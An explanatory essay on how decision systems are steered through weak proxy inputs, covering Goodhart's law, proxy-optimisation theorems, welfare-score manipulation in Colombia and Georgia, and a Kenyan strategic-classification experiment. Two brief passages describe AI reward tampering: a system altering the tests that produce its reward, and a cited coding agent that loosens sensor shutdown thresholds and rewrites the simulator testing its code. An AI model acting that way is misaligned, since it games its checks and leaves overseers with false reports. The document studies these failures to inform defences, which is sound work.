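# How AI and automated decision systems can be steered through their weakest measurements

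## How a decision system combines measurements it cannot fully trust

A decision system is a fixed procedure that turns measurements into a decision. Examples include a lender's program for granting small loans, a welfare office's points formula, the software that brakes a self-driving car and the rule by which a website orders its comments. The system's inputs are the measurements, readings, votes or reports that enter the decision, and people outside the system often supply them or can alter them. Steering means changing the system's decision in a chosen direction by acting on these inputs, without altering the system itself. People who steer a system often do so through an input that its operator considers minor.

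### Proxies

Decision systems rely on indirect measurements because the thing their owners care about is usually hard to observe. A welfare ministry that wants to help families in long-run poverty cannot measure that poverty directly, but it can count rooms, look at the floor and ask who in the house has work. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of a goal it cannot measure directly.

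In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call whoever makes the decision a "regulator", which assigns a true worth G(s) to every possible state of affairs s. The regulator has incomplete knowledge and cannot act on G, so it uses a proxy M(s), picking a threshold c and accepting the states for which M(s) is at least c. M and G differ even when nobody interferes. If M equals G plus random error, the cases with a high M tend to have a positive error, so their G is on average lower than their M. This is the simplest of the failures known as Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure avoids it.

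Colombia's first Census of the Poor, which municipalities carried out between 1994 and 2003, measured poverty by proxy nationwide. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied its records for about 18 million people in towns and cities. Interviewers took a questionnaire door to door, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The score combined fourteen items, including the main earner's schooling, the wall material, the type of toilet and income per head. An urban family that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance.

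### Weights and cut-offs

The weight of an input is how much the decision changes when the input changes by one unit. Where a score stands between the inputs and the decision, the weight is the change in the score. Take an invented lender with two inputs, A and B, each running from 0 to 100. It computes

score = 0.9A + 0.1B

and grants the loan if the score reaches a cut-off of 50. An applicant with A = 50 and B = 40 scores 45 + 4 = 49 and fails. If B rises to 50 the score is 50 and the applicant passes, although B has only a ninth of the weight of A.

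B adds between 0 and 10 points to the score, so it can decide the outcome only when A is near the cut-off, as it was here. An applicant with A below 44.4 fails even with a perfect B, and one with A at 55.6 or more passes even with a B of zero.

| A | B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 49 | fails |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | passes |
| 40 | 100 | 46 | fails |
| 60 | 0 | 54 | passes |
| 10 | 410 (no upper limit on B) | 50 | passes |

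The width of the band in which B decides depends as much on B's range as on the weights. It equals the range multiplied by the ratio of the weights, which is 100 × 0.1/0.9, or about 11 points of A. If the lender limits B to values between 40 and 60, the band shrinks to about 2 points (48.9 to 51.1) with the weights unchanged.

The last row of the table shows what happens without a limit. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general result for a setting in which many computers each propose an adjustment to a model in training and a central server adds up the proposals with fixed weights. One faulty computer with any weight other than zero can force any total, since a smaller weight only requires a larger false number. In the lender's terms, someone who controls B, knows A and wants a score of U sets B = (U − 0.9A)/0.1. The proof assumes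 that the attacker knows all the other inputs, but an attacker who only wants to clear a cut-off can send an enormous number without knowing them. The server could defend itself by setting the faulty computer's weight to zero, but Blanchard and colleagues note that it would first have to identify that computer.

A designer could also limit manipulation by making the whole decision less responsive to its inputs. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city government that asks n experts how likely an extreme storm is and spends ℓ times their average answer on flood barriers. Some of the experts have ties to a construction company, or own property that would lose value if the barriers went up. The city has a budget β for rewarding accurate forecasts once it knows whether the storm came, and the experts' combined stake in each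 unit of spending is at most γ. Under any payment rule, there are cases where the spending differs from what honest answers would have led to by at least (γ/β) × (ℓ²/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. Doubling the number of experts halves this bound, and halving ℓ cuts it to a quarter, but with half the ℓ the city also responds half as strongly to a true warning.

### Behaviour around two real cut-offs

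The Colombian formula capped the points each item could add to a family's score: 13.74 for income per head, 3.27 for rubbish collection and 1.48 for the share of children in the family. If the recorded answer for a family on 50 was falsely changed from "collected by a service" to "thrown on a lot", its score would drop to 46.73 and it would qualify. A family on 60 would still score too high to qualify after the same change.

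Local officials received the formula some time after July 1997. From 1998 the scores show a sharp jump in the number of families at exactly 47, and the jump grew in later years. Household surveys from the same period, in which nobody gained anything by looking poor, show no such jump. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, so whoever cheated had mostly altered the answers and let the program calculate the total. About 415,000 people in the records had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below the cut-off. One municipality recorded some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31.

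This is strong evidence that people falsify inputs once they know the cutoff, but weaker evidence about minor inputs. The jump does not show which answers officials changed, and 45,000 identical scores of 31 suggest wholesale fabrication more than a small change to one answer.

*Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) studies a welfare programme in Georgia using every component of each household's score from each interview. Benefits fall in steps as the score rises, with the largest drop at 65,000. The distribution of first-interview scores is smooth at that point, but final scores cluster just below it. Households may ask for a new interview after a year, and the share that did so jumped by 20 percentage points just above 65,000, from a base of 10 percent.

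To see what changed between interviews, McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared households that had asked to be interviewed again with those the welfare agency had chosen to revisit. Livestock fell noticeably more among the households that had asked, but land, buildings and house quality did not. Animals are easier to sell than land, and they can be moved to a neighbour's field before the inspector comes.

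The paper calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. A household just above the line also has the most reason to ask for an honest correction, and one that really sold its cow is poorer as a result. The researchers also didn't know the weights in the Georgian formula, so livestock may count for a little or a lot.

### Three senses of "low-valued"

An input may be low-valued because it has a small weight, because whoever is responsible for it makes little effort to check or protect it, or because it normally adds little information. It adds little information when it hardly varies or when other inputs already imply it. An input can have one of these properties without the others.

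The Colombian program divided each family's income per head by the year's minimum wage, and at one stage it asked the data-entry clerk in each municipality to type in that wage. The wage was the same for every family, so it carried no information about any particular one, but it affected the item worth the most points. It was also poorly guarded. Camacho and Conover found that the recorded points for income differed from their own calculation in 720 municipalities, and they offer a wrongly entered minimum wage, "by accident or on purpose", as an explanation. A clerk who typed too high a wage could make families across a whole municipality look poorer with a single entry.

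The number of children was the reverse case. The item on children could add less than a point and a half. It was fairly well guarded because families had to show identity cards, birth certificates or other papers, though stories circulated of families borrowing children for the interview. A smoke alarm differs from both because its silence on an ordinary day adds almost no information, but a single signal is enough to empty the building.

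Small weight and little information are especially easy to confuse. Kovacic's *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides on composite scores, lists two meanings of a weight: the relative importance of an input, and the rate at which one input trades off against another. The lender's weights set the trade-off, with nine points of B making up for one point of A, but they do not determine how much each input contributes to the differences between applicants. If every applicant has an A between 48 and 52 while B runs from 0 to 100, A separates the applicants by at most 3.6 points of score and B by as much as 10. A designer who assumes that B hardly matters because its weight is 0.1 may leave it unguarded, even though it accounts for most of the differences in score. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017) describes such misunderstandings about weights as common among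 people who build and use composite scores, and proposes measuring each input's importance separately.

### Four ways of steering

An attacker who wants a particular decision can go about it in four ways:

1. They can move a cheap input a long way, choosing one that costs little to change and pushing it so far that even a small weight carries the score over the cut-off.
2. They can make other inputs look unreliable, so that the system discounts honest readings and relies on one that the attacker controls.
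3. They can make an input fail, by blocking, freezing or withholding it, so that the decision rests on the remaining inputs or on whatever value the system puts in the gap.
4. They can falsify an input that nothing else checks, supplying a plausible value for a quantity that has only one source.

Blanchard and colleagues describe one way an attacker can make honest readings look unreliable. Suppose a system has five readings of the same quantity and, to guard against false ones, adopts the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This is always the reading nearest the average of all five. Three honest sources report 49, 50 and 51, and an attacker controls the other two. One of these reports 500, which pulls the average far from the honest readings, and the other reports 162.5, which is exactly where the average then lies. The system adopts 162.5 because the false 500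 has made the honest readings outliers.

The median of the same five readings is 51. As long as false readings are in the minority, the median lies within the range of the genuine ones. This remedy needs several sources for the same quantity, which the lender doesn't have. A and B measure different things, so a false value in one can't be detected from the other, and a median of the two would be meaningless.

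### Outsiders and systems that game themselves

In all four ways of steering, the person who acts on the inputs and the system's owner want different things. A different failure has the same outward result without that conflict. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which doesn't mean the pupils have learned more. If the teacher is the regulator and uses the grades to track how much the pupils learn, the teacher has made their own measurement unreliable, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. If someone else uses the grades and the teacher is an agent with other goals, the case is adversarial.

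The owner of a decision system can protect it against outsiders by guarding its inputs and limiting how much each one can affect the result. These measures do little when the system pursuing a score can also change that score. An AI system in training can do this if it can alter the sensors or tests that produce its reward. The owner then needs a check that the system cannot alter.

An organisation chart does not always show which case applies. In Colombia, the central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, and local politicians had their own use for low scores, although the municipal officials who ran the interviews look like part of the system because they worked for the state. Camacho and Conover found that the jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and smaller where there were more community organisations and newspapers sold more copies.

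## What an optimiser does when one measurement drops out

A lender or a welfare office scores each case and then decides. Other systems, such as a website that reorders its articles to get more clicks, continually make changes and keep the ones that raise their score. When such a system loses a measurement, it may keep moving resources away from whatever it no longer measures, because the resulting harm doesn't lower its score.

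### A goal with more parts than the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who wants a robot to improve the world but can't list everything they care about. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. The person's true utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. The robot receives a proxy for U that depends on only J of the L attributes, and it keeps changing the state to bring the proxy closer to its maximum.

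The robot has limited resources, so it can only reach states where a cost function C is zero or less. C rises with every attribute, so once C reaches zero, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility, U, is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. U is highest, at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a U of 14.1. Zhuang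 and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and true utility ended below its starting level each time.

The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI systems, where the structure of the performance measure is unusually easy to inspect.

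### Why the missing attribute falls to its floor

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its floor. If some omitted attribute k were still above its floor, the robot could lower k a little and use the freed budget to raise an attribute j that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This need not hurt the person, since the floor may be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which it does:

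1. For every level of utility u, the set of states with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u.
2. At least one attribute outside the proxy has a sufficiently low floor.

Under these conditions, continued optimisation pushes true utility below any value u, provided the floor is low enough for that u.

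The proof extends the same exchange between k and j. By compactness, the proxy has a highest value among all reachable states with true utility of at least u, at some state s\*. If the floor of k leaves room, lowering k slightly from s\* and spending the freed resources on j gives a reachable state with a higher proxy value. Any reachable state with a proxy value above that at s\* must have true utility below u. The robot's proxy value approaches the highest available anywhere, so it eventually passes the value at s\*, and from then on true utility is below u.

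The theorem also holds in reverse. If compactness fails, there is a proxy that the robot can maximise while true utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect compactness to diminishing returns through what they call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of cost when an attribute increases. Compactness holds if utility U and cost C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and if the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive minimum.

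### Two remedies and what they require

One remedy is to make the robot hold every attribute outside the proxy at its starting value. The person can then use the true utility function U as the proxy, with the missing attributes fixed at those values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes.

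The other remedy is for the person to check the state at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or turn it off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe choice would be to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing and uses any resources it frees to increase the proxy. Then, if the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, small gains in the proxy increase true utility. The person can repeat this with a new choice of attributes at each check, as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the time between checks. Progress stops when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

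Combining the two remedies reaches the best state, which neither necessarily reaches alone. At each check, the person builds the proxy from the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one for the other while holding everything else constant. The proof assumes smooth functions with diminishing returns and a person who can see the true state at every check.

### Freezing one reading

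The designers in this model leave something out of the objective themselves. An outsider can create the same gap in an objective that was complete. As an invented illustration, take a program that divides 100 units of river water between a town, which gets a units, and a wetland, which gets b. Gauges at both ends report how much arrives. The program turns a valve a little at a time to maximise

0.9 ln a + 0.1 ln b, with a + b = 100.

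One more unit of water adds 0.9/a to the score if it goes to the town and 0.1/b if it goes to the wetland. The optimum is a = 90 and b = 10, where both equal 0.01. The coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 are weights on percentage changes, so 1% more water for the town adds nine times as much to the score as 1% more for the wetland.

A developer who wants to build on the wetland jams the gauge there at 10. The wetland's part of the score then stays at 0.1 ln 10, so every unit the program moves to the town raises the total.

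| Town (a) | Wetland (b) | Score from the gauges | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 4.280 | 4.280 |
| 95 | 5 | 4.329 | 4.259 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.366 | 4.136 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.374 | 3.913 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | 4.375 | 3.454 |

The score from the gauges can rise by at most 0.9 ln(100/90), or about 0.095. The true score falls without limit as b approaches zero, but slowly, by about 0.23 for each tenfold cut in b. Moving the first unit away from the wetland lowers the true score by only 0.0006, which would be hard to notice. At b = 1 the loss is as bad as losing 13% of the water in both places, and at b = 0.001 it is as bad as losing 56%.

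The developer has steered the program through the input with the smaller coefficient, without touching the program or the valve. An even smaller coefficient wouldn't save the wetland. At 0.01, the best b would be 1, and a jammed gauge would still reduce it to zero, though the true score would fall more slowly.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's notation, the jammed gauge has cut J from two to one. Their first remedy still works if the program can keep the valve where it was, but their second fails if the person checking the program reads the same gauge.

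### A program that knows the gauge has failed

Suppose instead that the program is built to maximise the score for the water that actually arrives, and that it takes the broken gauge into account. The valve setting implies that b = 100 − a, so the program maximises 0.9 ln a + 0.1 ln(100 − a) and stays at 90 and 10.

The optimum also stays the same if an unknown share of the wetland's water leaks away. If a fraction f arrives, the wetland's term becomes 0.1 ln f + 0.1 ln(100 − a), and the valve setting doesn't affect 0.1 ln f. A loss of fixed size would shift the optimum slightly in the wetland's favour. If the first 2 units always soaked into the riverbed, the program would send the wetland 11.8 units instead of 10.

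The attack therefore works on a program that optimises the reading. It can also work on one that optimises for the real water but has not detected that the gauge has failed. As that program closes the valve, the gauge still reads 10, and if the program gives more weight to gauges than to valve settings, it will infer that the wetland has another source of water. To be safe, the program needs an objective defined over the water, a way to detect that the gauge has failed, and a model of how the valve affects the wetland. The model is easy to provide here because the total is known, but harder where the program has to estimate a quantity from incomplete readings.

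### Goodhart's law with an opponent

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with that wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it famous.

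Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail. One is random error. Another is that optimising the proxy can push the world into a region where the proxy's old relation to the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. The regulator's own action can also break the relation, as when someone fills a windy site with windmills and changes the wind there. In the adversarial variant, another person with different goals breaks it.

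In their formal sketch of the adversarial case, the regulator has a metric M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is an error. The other person, the agent, has a goal G_A, knows the regulator's metric and acts first, keeping states where M_A = G_A × X is high. In an invented example, X and G_A are each +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. A regulator who selects for a high M_R tends to get states with X = +1, and G_A is +1 in half of them. If the agent first removes the two combinations whose product is negative, only (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) remain. The regulator still selects for X = +1, but G_A is now +1 in every such state. The agent's metric doesn't track the agent's goal until the regulator acts, because half the states the agent kept are bad for the agent.

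A regulator can also create the agent's motive by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects, after a story from colonial India in which people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

In the wetland example, the error is the gap between the two scores, 0.1 ln(10/b). Because the developer jammed the gauge, this error grows as b shrinks. A program that selects for a high score therefore selects for a large error, which means a dry wetland.

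Majka and El-Mhamdi examine how much such a dependence matters. They study what happens to a goal G as someone selects for ever higher values of a proxy M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error. They call the outcome benign if M loses its correlation with G but G still rises to its maximum, weak if the expected value of G stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if G falls to its minimum. When G and ξ are both normally distributed and G varies more than ξ, the outcome is benign even if G and ξ are correlated.

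The strong outcome occurs when extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution and large errors tend to accompany a low G. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly describes optimisation turning from useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, however, G falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, given the particular dependence they use between the errors and G.

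The jammed gauge produces the strong outcome, because the true score falls towards its minimum as the program maximises the other score. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave opponents to future work. The wetland example suggests that studying a sensor's natural errors is not enough to rule out the strong outcome, because a gauge that was accurate for years becomes dangerous once someone jams it.

### Spoofing, filtering and co-option

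Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the classification to settings with several agents. Two of his five classes do not require hostile agents. In "accidental steering", individually harmless actions combine to push a system past a threshold. He cites two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. In a "coordination failure", agents with compatible goals waste resources competing with each other. A third class, adversarial optimisation, includes the case with M_R and M_A.

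The other two classes concern the victim's data and the machinery it runs on. In Manheim's sketch, the victim receives public data D(x|t) about the state of the world at time t, builds a model from it, and uses the model to choose actions that bring a reward f(x|t).

| Class | What the opponent does | Manheim's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input spoofing | Generates events x that enter D and mislead the model | False reviews; market orders that a trader places and quickly cancels |
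| Active input spoofing | Plants sources that look useful to a victim that chooses which data to collect | Decoy sources; crowds of fake identities |
| Input filtering | Hides true events, so that D gives a distorted picture | Trades made privately so that others can't see them |
| Goal co-option | Changes the victim's reward function, its outputs, or its stored data and labels | Flipped labels in training data |

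Manheim notes that an opponent who can't fabricate arbitrary data can still succeed by filtering it. For example, discouraging unhappy customers from writing reviews has much the same effect as adding false praise.

The attack on the wetland could fall into any of three of these rows. The developer could keep the real flow from registering (filtering), attach a device that sends the number 10 (spoofing) or overwrite the readings in the program's database (co-option). The program would respond the same way each time, but the owner would have to guard the riverbank against filtering and the server against co-option. Co-option also includes rewriting the reward function, which isn't steering as defined here because it changes the system itself rather than an input.

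Sometimes an opponent can withhold an input without falsifying anything. Some electricity markets use a known optimisation procedure to set prices and decide which plants run. An owner can move the price by strategically scheduling maintenance on power plants or lines, and Manheim reports that Enron did this legally. The plant or line really is out of service, so a check for false readings would find nothing wrong.

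The defences Manheim reviews include systems that optimise less hard, such as Taylor's "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the options. He thinks such limits can prevent accidental over-optimisation but don't protect against agents who exploit the system. The wetland example only partly supports this. If the program picks at random from the top tenth of all evenly spaced valve settings while the gauge is jammed, the town gets between 90 and 100 units and the wetland gets 5 on average. The expected loss in true score is the same as from losing 5% of the water everywhere. That is far better than the maximiser's result, but the developer has still halved the wetland's supply.

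### The objection from floors and bounded losses

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth agrees that maximising a proxy tends to end badly but argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition doesn't explain why. He finds the condition too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm, because the harm also depends on how low each attribute can go. In one example, someone cares about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Compactness holds wherever the person starts, but true utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if they started at (3, 3) and rises from 4 to 4.25 if they started at (2, 2).

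The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can clearly still do damage when utility has such a limit. If U can never fall below some value, every state within the resource limit has at least that utility, and the set of these states is unbounded because the definition ignores the floors.

Both objections apply to the claim that the wetland's true score falls without limit. If the valve can't close beyond 1 unit, the true score stops falling at 4.136. The unlimited fall also depends on the logarithm. Converting the true score to a scale from 0 to 1 that ranks every allocation in the same order would make the loss finite without changing how the program or the wetland behaves.

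The best reply is Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute outside the proxy starts above its floor, and that every reachable state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. An optimiser that settles drives the attribute to its floor, so the final state is worse than the starting state. The condition uses only the ranking of states, so a change of scale makes no difference.

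The wetland satisfies Actual Balance for any floor below 10, because the program started at the best allocation and every other allocation is worse. Had it started at 50 and 50, with a true score of 3.912, a jammed gauge and a floor of 1 would have raised the true score to 4.136, still 0.144 short of the best possible. This kind of attack is therefore certain to harm a system that was already working well, but it may improve a badly tuned one.

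Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion when the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. They compare an agent that acts without any information with a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective. In the settings they consider, the capable agent does much worse because it can rearrange the world in pursuit of that objective. They define a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold between the two agents' results.

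The paper proves that an objective which keeps a very capable agent above the threshold must contain at least D/p bits of information about what its designer wants. Here p is the agent's highest chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments, and D grows as the reward from maximising an arbitrary objective approaches zero. The paper argues that this much information is prohibitive in practice, but that depends heavily on D. If the threshold is 0.5 and the reward from maximising an arbitrary objective is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or less than 300 megabytes, which is a lot of human feedback but not an impossible amount. The bound becomes prohibitive only if D or 1/p is far larger. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The paper relaxes this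 assumption only for groups of outcomes that all have the same value.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable proxy with very little information can still do some good if the agent optimises it only gently. In their example of strong optimisation, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages. The agent tampers with its own measurements by loosening the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then changing the simulator that tests its code.

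Neth also doubts the remedies. Updating the proxy as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose requires someone to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He prefers the modest rule of optimising the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, though he warns that the effects may be delayed and that an adversary or a natural disaster may be the real cause of a decline. In the wetland example, an operator who relied on the gauges would never stop, because the score keeps rising as b falls to 0. The rule would work only for an operator with another source of information about the wetland, such as a second gauge or a visit to the site.

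## A phone-based score in Kenya: why cheap signals can outweigh important ones

An input's manipulation cost is the money, time or trouble it takes someone to change that input by a given amount. People weigh this cost against what a different decision is worth to them. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured it for dozens of phone habits in an experiment in Nairobi, then used the results to build a scoring rule meant to stay accurate after people learn how it works.

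Björkegren and colleagues modelled the experiment on digital credit. A digital lender's app runs in the background of a borrower's phone and uses records of calls, texts and app use to calculate a credit score. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have a reason to find out what raises the score, and the researchers cite a Bloomberg story about a man who spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula, then took $30,000 from the lender in a day.

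### How far it pays to move an input

Suppose the decision is an amount of money, such as the size of a payment, and the rule is linear:

decision = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input, each β is its weight and α is a constant. Every input has a natural value, the one it would have if nothing depended on it. In the model, moving an input by d away from its natural value costs the person ½cd², where c is larger for inputs that are harder to move. Moving an input twice as far therefore costs four times as much.

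The move raises the decision by βd, so the person's net gain is

βd − ½cd².

This is highest when β − cd = 0, so the person moves the input by d = β/c. The decision then moves by β times that amount, or β²/c.

The invented lender from earlier scores applicants by 0.9A + 0.1B. Suppose each point of score is worth one unit of money to the applicant, A has a cost of 81, and B has a cost of 0.01.

| Input | Weight β | Cost c | Input moves by β/c | Score moves by β²/c |
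|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 81 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

B has the smaller weight but moves the score a hundred times as far. With that change, the earlier applicant who missed the cut-off by one point would have passed.

A small weight alone doesn't make an input dangerous. If both inputs cost the same to move, A shifts the score 81 times as far as B, because the formula squares the weight. B shifts the score further only when A costs more than 81 times as much to move as B, and in this example A costs 8,100 times as much.

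The ratio β²/c also has the advantage of not depending on the units. If the lender counted B in tens, its weight and cost would both rise to 1, and the ratio would still be 1. Weights or costs alone can't be compared across inputs, since one input may be a number of texts and another a number of seconds.

The formula applies to a reward that grows steadily with the score. With a cut-off, an applicant needs only enough points to reach it, but the same ratio determines the cost of gaining them. Gaining one point through a single input requires changing that input by 1/β, which costs c/(2β²), or 50 for A and 0.5 for B. An applicant who is one point short will change B if the loan is worth more than 0.5.

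### Paying people to change their habits

Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners through the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and installed the app, Smart Sensing, on their phones. It recorded over 1,000 features of each person's phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location.

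In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered money for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assigned the behaviour and the amount at random, so they could attribute differences between groups to the offers rather than to who received them. A few offers instead deducted money for each call or text.

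If people respond as the model assumes, a price of β per action changes the behaviour by β/c, so the researchers can calculate c from the change. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the results for some sixty behaviours. The last column below converts a selection of these results into the response the model predicts at a price of one cent.

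| Behaviour | Cost c | Extra units for one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person who texts the participant | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Second of average evening call length | 19,761 | less than 0.0001 |

Texts were by far the easiest input to change. Calls were harder, and getting someone else to call was harder than making a call. Averages and measures of variation were harder to change than simple counts.

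The individual estimates are rough. In the raw data, paying one cent per text led to 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16.1, so that result alone could be chance. There is much stronger evidence that people respond to the offers at all, because a joint test across behaviours rejected no response with p below 0.001. The very large cost estimates mean only that hardly anyone changed the behaviour for the sums on offer. The estimation method also pushes the cost estimates up where the response is weak.

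Björkegren and colleagues checked two assumptions of the model. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the price, as ½cd² implies, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. Behaviours that were easy to change on average also varied more between people, which is important for the score's accuracy.

### Why uneven ability does the damage

Gaming is a problem for the owner because some people are better at it than others. If everyone raised their score by the same amount, the owner could subtract that amount from the constant α and lose nothing. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier, on average, to change their behaviour. When differences that the survey didn't capture are included, a person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th.

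The model gives each person a gaming ability γ and divides all their costs by it. Their decision then moves by γS, where S is the sum of β²/c over all the inputs. If γ is unrelated to the person's other characteristics and the owner adjusts α for the average shift, the expected squared error is

error on natural behaviour + Var(γ) × S².

If γ does not vary, the second term disappears. Björkegren and colleagues simulated that case, and the rule stayed equally accurate however easy manipulation became, though people still wasted effort on manipulating it. When γ does vary, the owner cannot tell whether a high scorer is a suitable applicant or a skilled manipulator.

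Gaming can improve a score if the people who are good at it are the ones the owner is looking for. In the appendix's simulation of this case, ordinary regression becomes more accurate after people respond to it. When the people who are bad at gaming are the ones the owner is looking for, the squared error of ordinary regression more than triples. A rule fitted with knowledge of the link between gaming ability and what the owner is looking for does better than ordinary regression in both cases, but the owner has to know which case applies.

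### Why ordinary regularisation does not help

The comparison rule in the experiment was fitted with LASSO, a standard method for fitting linear rules. LASSO minimises the squared error on past data plus a penalty, which is the sum of the absolute weights multiplied by a number λ that the designer chooses. The penalty shrinks all the weights and sets those on less useful inputs to zero. This is a form of regularisation, which keeps a rule from relying on coincidences in the data.

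LASSO's penalty doesn't include manipulation costs. The term Var(γ) × S² also penalises the weights, but it divides each squared weight by the cost of moving that input. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the first of two inputs predicts better but costs an eighth as much to move. As the penalty strength λ increases, LASSO drops the second input and keeps the first, which people can easily change. The robust rule shifts weight from the first input to the second as manipulation costs fall. Ordinary regularisation comes close to the robust rule only when all inputs cost about the same to move. In that case, according to the appendix, the robust rule shrinks the weights much like ridge regression, which penalises squared weights.

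To train the robust rule, the researchers look for the weights that give the smallest error after people respond to them, accepting a worse fit to past data. In a simulation with three inputs, ordinary regression puts a weight of 3.01 on the input that is easiest to manipulate. Its squared error is 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people respond. The robust rule gives that input a weight of 0.29, and its squared error is 7.27 on the training data and 6.86 once people respond.

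Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. The owner commits to a rule, and people then change their inputs, at a cost, to get a better result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues showed in *Strategic Classification* (2016) that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large problems. They also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost, which covers the linear rule and quadratic costs of the Kenyan study. Björkegren and colleagues believe they were the first to estimate such a rule from data and test it on people with a real reason to game it.

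Many companies instead keep the rule secret and retrain it from time to time. Each retraining treats the latest behaviour as fixed, although the new rule will change it again. In the three-input simulation, the retrained rule keeps swinging between a high and a low weight on the easily manipulated input, and its error in use never falls below 1,000 in the rounds the paper reports. Training on the data from all earlier rounds eventually reduces the error to 7.19, but only after several rounds of bad decisions.

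### What changed in the rule for income

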